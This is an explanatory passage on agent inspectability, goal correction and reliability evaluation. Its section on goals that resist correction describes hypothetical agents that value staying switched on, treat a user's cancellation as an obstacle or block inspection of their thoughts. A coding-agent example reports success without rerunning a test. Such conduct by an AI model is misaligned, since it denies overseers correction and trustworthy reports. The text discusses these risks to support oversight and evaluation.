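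Conjecture withheld most technical details from its 2023 proposal because it did not want to help competitors build more powerful AI. *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal* objects that outsiders would then have to trust that the system is safe, as they do with opaque models. The design depends on people being able to inspect it, so it loses much of its appeal if only its owner can do so. The response also warns that others might copy the system's abilities without its safety properties.

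### What people can miss in a readable agent

People may not read an agent's internal transcripts even when they are readable. Herd expects capable agents to produce transcripts far too long for people to check. If an agent wrote a million words a day, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 67 hours to read each day's output. A supervisor could use another language model to pick out the important passages, but would then depend on that model's judgement.

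Thousands of learned rules cause a similar problem in a cognitive architecture. The older version of Soar that learned 1,263 rules for arithmetic produced a record that people could read line by line, but few would have recognised it as addition. A developer investigating a particular mistake can follow the trace to the few rules involved, but the trace is much less useful for predicting what the agent will do in a new situation.

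The meaning of a goal can also change while its wording stays the same. Suppose the robot has the goal "keep the kitchen clean", and experience teaches it to treat unlabelled leftovers as rubbish. The goal still looks harmless to a reader. Herd calls this representational drift and accepts that writing goals in plain language does not prevent it. Examples of what the robot should and should not throw away would help a supervisor detect the change, because they test how the robot interprets the goal.

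The control that lets an owner edit an agent's goals, for example to withdraw a cake order, could also let an intruder add new ones. In a debate with Kirk-Giannini, the critic Yum argues that making AI systems easier to align makes them more useful to malicious people. Kirk-Giannini replies that his claim with Goldstein concerned only catastrophes in which people lose control of AI. That answers the objection to their paper, but a developer has to consider misuse as well as loss of control.

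### Goals and drives that work against correction

The parts that make an agent easier to inspect may also make it more capable of acting alone. Herd accepts this. He expects lasting memory and better control over long tasks to make language models more capable, and thinks they could bring dangerous AI closer. An ordinary language model that retains nothing after a conversation can't carry a mistaken plan into the next one. A developer who adds episodic memory and lasting intentions removes that protection, and needs the memory controls described above to replace it.

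Copying human motivation would add further dangers. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, has warned that a system that learns from reward somewhat as a brain does, but lacks human social instincts, could pursue its goals ruthlessly. Adding humanlike drives might not help, because people also have drives such as jealousy and a desire for status. Learning from rewards can also turn a means into a goal, as happened on a small scale with the agent that collected unneeded keys. An agent that came to value staying switched on in the same way would have a reason to avoid being stopped. Developers can adopt Soar's separate memories and decision cycle without adding drives of this kind.

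Even an agent without such drives may resist correction if its commitment to a goal is too strong. A BDI intention protects a task from distraction, but the planner can treat a user who withdraws the task as another obstacle. Herd considered adding the goal of keeping the agent's goals stable, but noted in a footnote that this could conflict with letting people change them. An agent with that goal might have a reason to stop a user from inspecting its thoughts, since the inspection could lead to its goals being changed.

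One solution is to prevent the agent from dropping a commitment for its own reasons, but let the user cancel it. The robot isn't allowed to abandon the cake just because tidying looks more rewarding, but if the user withdraws the request, ordinary code cancels the task and the planner cannot override it. The code should also check who sent the withdrawal. Otherwise, a line of text on a recipe website could cancel the cake while the party is still on.

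## Evaluating how an agent behaves, beyond whether it succeeds

How closely people must supervise an agent depends on how often it fails and whether they can predict its failures. A success rate measures only how often the agent fails. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that it succeeds eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

Two agents with the same 90% success rate can behave very differently. Suppose an erratic kitchen robot has a 10% chance of failing each time it does an errand, while a steady one always completes 90 of its 100 errands and always fails at the other ten. If each robot repeats one randomly chosen errand on eight days, the erratic robot has a 43% chance of succeeding every time and the steady one has a 90% chance. An owner can learn which ten errands the steady robot fails at and do those by hand, but would have to check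 every errand the erratic robot does.

Researchers use two measures to separate these cases. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed.

### Sixteen correct answers in a row

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied both measures to 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs at the front of a picture without steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. Eighteen models answered each question six times, without tools.

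The strictest score is the chance that a model answers all four variants correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in total. Occasional mistakes lower this score sharply. A model that gets a question right in five of six runs scores 83% on single tries, but if an evaluator draws four of those six runs at random, the chance that all four are right is 33%.

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single tries and averaged 86% on the strict score. The last column of this table, calculated from the single-try scores, gives the strict score each model would have if all its answers were independent.

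| Model | Single try | All 16 correct | All 16 correct if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

The real scores are much higher because each model's mistakes cluster on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra is close to the steady robot, since it usually got a question right every time or wrong every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never got right, and half from questions it got right only sometimes. Asking several times and taking the majority answer can help only with the questions a model sometimes gets right.

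About 73% of the wrong answers came from errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects. More reasoning did little to prevent these errors. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at high effort instead of low, its strict score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 67% to 70% on pictures. A robot that runs on Soar would be subject to the same kinds of errors from its camera software.

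The exam exaggerates how often models fail at everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development. It also has no equivalent human score, because people answered only one question from each family, once. They were right 90.8% of the time. If each answer independently had that chance of being right, a person would get 16 out of 16 about 21% of the time, although people's mistakes presumably cluster too. The exam is therefore good evidence that single-try scores overstate how dependable a model is, but it doesn't establish that people are more dependable.

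### Repeated runs of whole agents

Agents that use tools can be much less consistent. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 completed 94% of the tasks at least once but only 18% every time. GPT-6 Astra had the fifth-best average, at 58%, but completed 47% of the tasks in all 20 runs, the second-best result.

Some leading models lose far less. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which tests long sequences of calls to other software, the strongest models scored only 2 to 4 points lower when they had to succeed in all five runs than they did on average, while GPT-5.4 mini scored 26 points lower. When one success in five runs was enough, all the models scored between 85% and 92%, so a harness that retries can hide most of the difference between them. But retrying works only if something detects the failure and the failed attempt did no damage,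 such as refunding the wrong customer.

Consistency matters more for deciding whether to leave a model unattended than for ranking models. In *OpenGameEval* (2026), a test of programming inside a game engine, success fell by about 31 points when models had to succeed in all five attempts instead of at least one. But the ranking of the models stayed much the same as on single attempts, with a correlation of 0.90.

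Estimates of consistency can be unstable. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested the model Sonnet twice in the same configuration. Its results varied on 25% of 87 tasks in one set of runs and on 46% of a 50-task subset in the other.

### Reliability as a separate quantity

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous. They defined twelve measures in four groups:

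| Group | What it covers | How the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same results, actions and costs each time | Five runs of every task |
| Robustness | Little loss of accuracy when conditions change | Tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Confidence that matches actual success | The agent rated its confidence after each task |
| Safety | Few violations of rules, and mild ones | A language model judged the trajectories |

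For consistency of results, they average (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on each task. The erratic robot, with p = 0.9 on every errand, scores 0.64, while the steady robot, which either always succeeds or always fails at a given errand, scores 1. A robot that failed at everything would also score 1, so the measure is only useful alongside accuracy. The overall reliability score leaves out safety because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

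Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Accuracy rose a lot over that period, but reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and hardly at all on general research tasks. Confidence ratings became more accurate and violations rarer, but consistency barely improved. Agents coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when an instruction was reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task.

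This trend may already be out of date. On the strict score in *Humanity's First Exam*, Claude Fable rose from 50% in version 5.1 to 74% in version 5.2, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92%, up from 83% for GPT-6 Astra. Accuracy rose too, so the gains do not come from reliability alone. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) also found that newer models solved hard tasks more reliably when they could use many more tokens than benchmarks usually allow. Some apparent unreliability may therefore come from agents hitting a limit before they finish.

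How much reliability an agent needs depends on whether someone checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of its tasks may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews every result, but unacceptable when it works on its own. The survey *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability and governability to the four groups for agents that act on the world or keep memories. Cancelling tasks at random points, as the previous section describes, would test part of both.

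### Five scores for a whole trajectory

Reliability measures don't identify which function failed. In October 2026, Upreti and colleagues proposed a method for doing so, called agentic cognitive depth. It gives an agent a score from 0 to 1 for each of control flow, memory, tools, planning and self-monitoring. Most language-model agents already have the first four. For each score, an evaluator makes a controlled change to a task, called a perturbation, and compares the agent's behaviour with and without it.

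| Score | What the agent does if the score is high | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Context sensitivity | Responds to relevant details and ignores irrelevant ones | Make one edit that should change the response and one that should not |
| Temporal continuity | Keeps facts and commitments straight over a long run | Add a fact that a later message contradicts, or put more steps between a fact and its use |
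| Multimodal coordination | Does better with several tools or senses together than with the best one alone | Take away all but one, and repeat for each |
| Adaptive interaction | Changes its approach after a failure | Make tools return different kinds of error |
| Metacognitive monitoring | Estimates its own limits and acts on the estimate | Vary the difficulty, include impossible tasks and ask for predictions of success |

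The test of context sensitivity needs both an edit that should change the agent's behavior and one that should not. A robot that always brings two eggs will correctly ignore a change in the user's greeting, but it will also ignore a request for three eggs. An agent that goes through the same long procedure for trivial and difficult requests also has low context sensitivity.

Upreti and colleagues illustrate the scores with a coding agent that has to fix a failing test. The agent correctly changes a comparison from "<" to "<=", but the test then fails for a different reason. While editing the file again, the agent accidentally restores the "<", then reports success without rerunning the test. A success rate would count this as one failed task. On the five scores, losing the first edit is a failure of memory, treating the new error like the old one is a failure of planning, and the unchecked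 report is a failure of control flow and planning. An evaluator could also count that report as a failure of self-monitoring. Upreti and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria overlap, which would make it hard for two evaluators to score the same run alike.

### Two robots with the same success rate

Suppose two kitchen robots each complete 80 of 100 ordinary errands. An evaluator then gives each robot 20 errands that depend on a correction the user made 50 steps earlier, and another 20 in which a door jams or a tool returns an error.

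| Score | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Context sensitivity | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Temporal continuity | 0.95 (used the correction in 19 of 20) | 0.30 (6 of 20) |
| Multimodal coordination | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Adaptive interaction | 0.20 (tried another way in 4 of 20) | 0.90 (18 of 20) |
| Metacognitive monitoring | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Robot A's profile predicts that when the pantry door jams, it will keep pulling at the handle instead of asking for help or looking for eggs elsewhere. Robot B will find a way round the door, but it may cook the eggs for someone who mentioned an allergy that morning. A café with old equipment and new customers every day might prefer B, whereas a family with allergies should prefer A. The robots' success rates are equal on this test's mix of errands, but would differ in a kitchen with more jammed doors or more facts to remember.

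Robot B's low score for temporal continuity is not enough to determine what to repair. The robot may have failed to store the correction, failed to retrieve it, or retrieved it and then ignored it.

Real agents can also have similar average scores but different weaknesses. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) distinguishes agents that are "consistent but capped" from those that are "sometimes perfect but brittle". On a task with several kinds of fault, Claude Fable 5 never produced a perfect result but never scored below 0.82 out of 1.

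No one has yet tested agentic cognitive depth empirically. Its published profiles are illustrative estimates, and Upreti and colleagues leave the experiments to future work. Their main prediction is that agents with equal success rates will differ in profile, and that these differences will predict how the agents fail in use. If robot A got stuck no more often than robot B in real kitchens, the profile would be useless for choosing between them.

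The framework has a clear advantage for comparing a cognitive architecture with a language-model agent because it needs only a record of what each system did. Neither design has to serve as the standard, whereas OntoAgent was the standard for the measures in the HARMONIC study.

### DeepMind's ten faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026) presents Google DeepMind's framework for comparing AI systems with people. The framework divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions (including planning and resisting unhelpful impulses). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

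An evaluation has three stages:

1. The system does a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, vary in format and difficulty, and have an independent auditor.
2. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education does the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools.
3. For each faculty, the evaluator calculates the percentage of people whom the system outperforms.

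A system's profile might show that it outperforms 95% of people in reasoning but 20% in memory, whereas the AGI definition that gave GPT-5 a total of 57% combines such results into one score. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that scores below the human median in any faculty to struggle with at least some real work.

The framework measures what a system can do, regardless of how. Its memory faculty includes discarding outdated information and remembering to do something on a cue, such as buying milk on reaching the shop. A Soar agent with an episodic memory and a language-model agent with a searchable log would get the same score if they did these things equally well. That is fair to both designs, but it leaves out half of the case for cognitive architectures, which is that people can inspect and correct them. A developer could test this separately by planting ten false facts in each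 agent's memory and timing how long a person takes to find and fix them.

Burnell and colleagues also choose to evaluate the whole system, including its built-in tools. Companies often don't disclose how their products work, the parts may be impossible to separate, and a score for the model alone would not describe what people use. The drawback, which Reynolds also saw in attached databases, is that if a system may search the internet during a history test, its score measures the search rather than its memory.

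The paper gives no scores for real systems, and its three example profiles are hypothetical. It finds large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Metacognition and learning are two of the functions that architecture researchers say language-model agents lack, so the framework can't yet settle much of that dispute.

### Whether a human test measures the same thing in a machine

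Inferring a language model's other abilities from its answers to a few questions is unsafe. Psychologists can do this with people because human abilities tend to go together, so anyone who can follow a difficult logical argument can almost certainly count the mugs in a picture. Kelly and colleagues compared 19 kinds of question and found that those easier for people tended to be harder for models, with a correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Models did badly at counting objects and reading text in images, which were among the easiest tasks for people.

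A model may perform inconsistently even on questions that test the same ability. A person who fails one of four nearly identical counting questions will probably struggle with the other three, but for the leading models, failing one question in a family of similar ones only weakly predicted failing the rest. A score based on a handful of questions may therefore be a poor guide to how a model will do on others like them.

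A low score on a human memory test would be useful if it reliably predicted an agent's trouble with long tasks, even if people and machines reach their scores in different ways. The case for human tests therefore depends on whether the scores predict performance at work, and Burnell and colleagues accept that researchers still have to show this. The evidence from *Humanity's First Exam* is a reason to test each ability directly, with many questions, rather than to abandon comparison with people.

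Contamination is a more practical problem. A high score may reflect recall if the test or its answers were in the model's training data, as with the famous water jug puzzle. Most established psychological tests have been in print for years, so DeepMind's framework calls for private ones. Writing new questions in a familiar form may not prevent recall. In 8% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, the model missed a changed detail and either solved the familiar version of the puzzle or accepted a false premise. Evaluators can use changed puzzles to detect recall, since a model that relies on it will tend to give the old answer.

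The harness also affects the score. McFadyen and colleagues gave six models up to 30 million tokens per attempt and let them submit an answer as many as 999 times. In one condition, the models received feedback on whether each answer was right. Allowing repeated submissions raised scores on every benchmark, while the benefit of more tokens or feedback depended on the task. A high score obtained with such feedback, or with Lean checking the proofs, is weak evidence of self-monitoring.

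Agents also fail differently in different harnesses. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) classified 56 failures on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. Agents in one harness failed mostly because they reported the wrong measurement, while those in another failed mostly because they ran out of time or lacked software they needed. Describing either pattern as a weakness of the model would be a mistake.

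### Looking inside and taking parts out

Access to an agent's internal state can help a developer explain a failure that behavioural tests only detect. For robot B, a developer who can read the stored facts and the prompts can find out whether the correction never reached the model or reached it but didn't affect its output.

This is harder inside the language model. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that detects a piece of information in the network's activity. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it. Upreti and colleagues consider such methods the most precise source of evidence and the hardest to scale up. Most companies that buy access to a commercial model can't use them.

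Removing a component tests whether it contributes anything. If an agent with a self-monitor completes 80% of its tasks and the same agent without it completes 79%, the monitor probably adds little on those tasks, however sophisticated it looks. Three precautions make the comparison more informative:

- **Replace the part instead of deleting it.** A prompt that tells the model to consult a missing monitor may confuse it. A dummy monitor that approves everything keeps the rest of the agent unchanged.
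- **Match the computing budget.** If the real monitor triples the number of model calls, compare it with an agent that spends the same number on extra attempts.
- **Look for parts that cover for each other.** An agent might complete 80% of its tasks with both notes and a searchable log, 79% without the notes, 78% without the log, and 55% without either. Removing one part at a time would make both seem useless.

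### A short procedure

A developer can combine these methods in five steps:

1. **Fix the system.** Record the model version, prompts, tools, retry rules and token limits, and restore the same starting memory before every run. Otherwise later runs may benefit from what the agent learned in earlier ones.
2. **Repeat the runs.** Report the average, the share of tasks the agent completes every time, and whether it keeps failing at the same ones. With one run on each of 100 tasks, two equally good agents with an 80% success rate can easily differ by up to 11 points through chance alone. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), which compared coding agents on a task with flight data, runs of the same agent and model varied almost three times as much as the different pairings did.
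3. **Perturb one function.** To test memory, change only the number of steps between a fact and its use. Run the unchanged task as well, so that ordinary variation doesn't look like an effect.
4. **Remove one component.** Choose the one that should handle the perturbation. If robot A's replanning module works, replacing it with a dummy should lower the score on errands with jammed doors and have little effect on the others.
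5. **Read the trajectories, including the successful ones.** A robot may ignore the user's correction, go to the fridge for eggs, find the fridge door jammed, and end up in the pantry, where the eggs are. Its success rate would count that as a good run.
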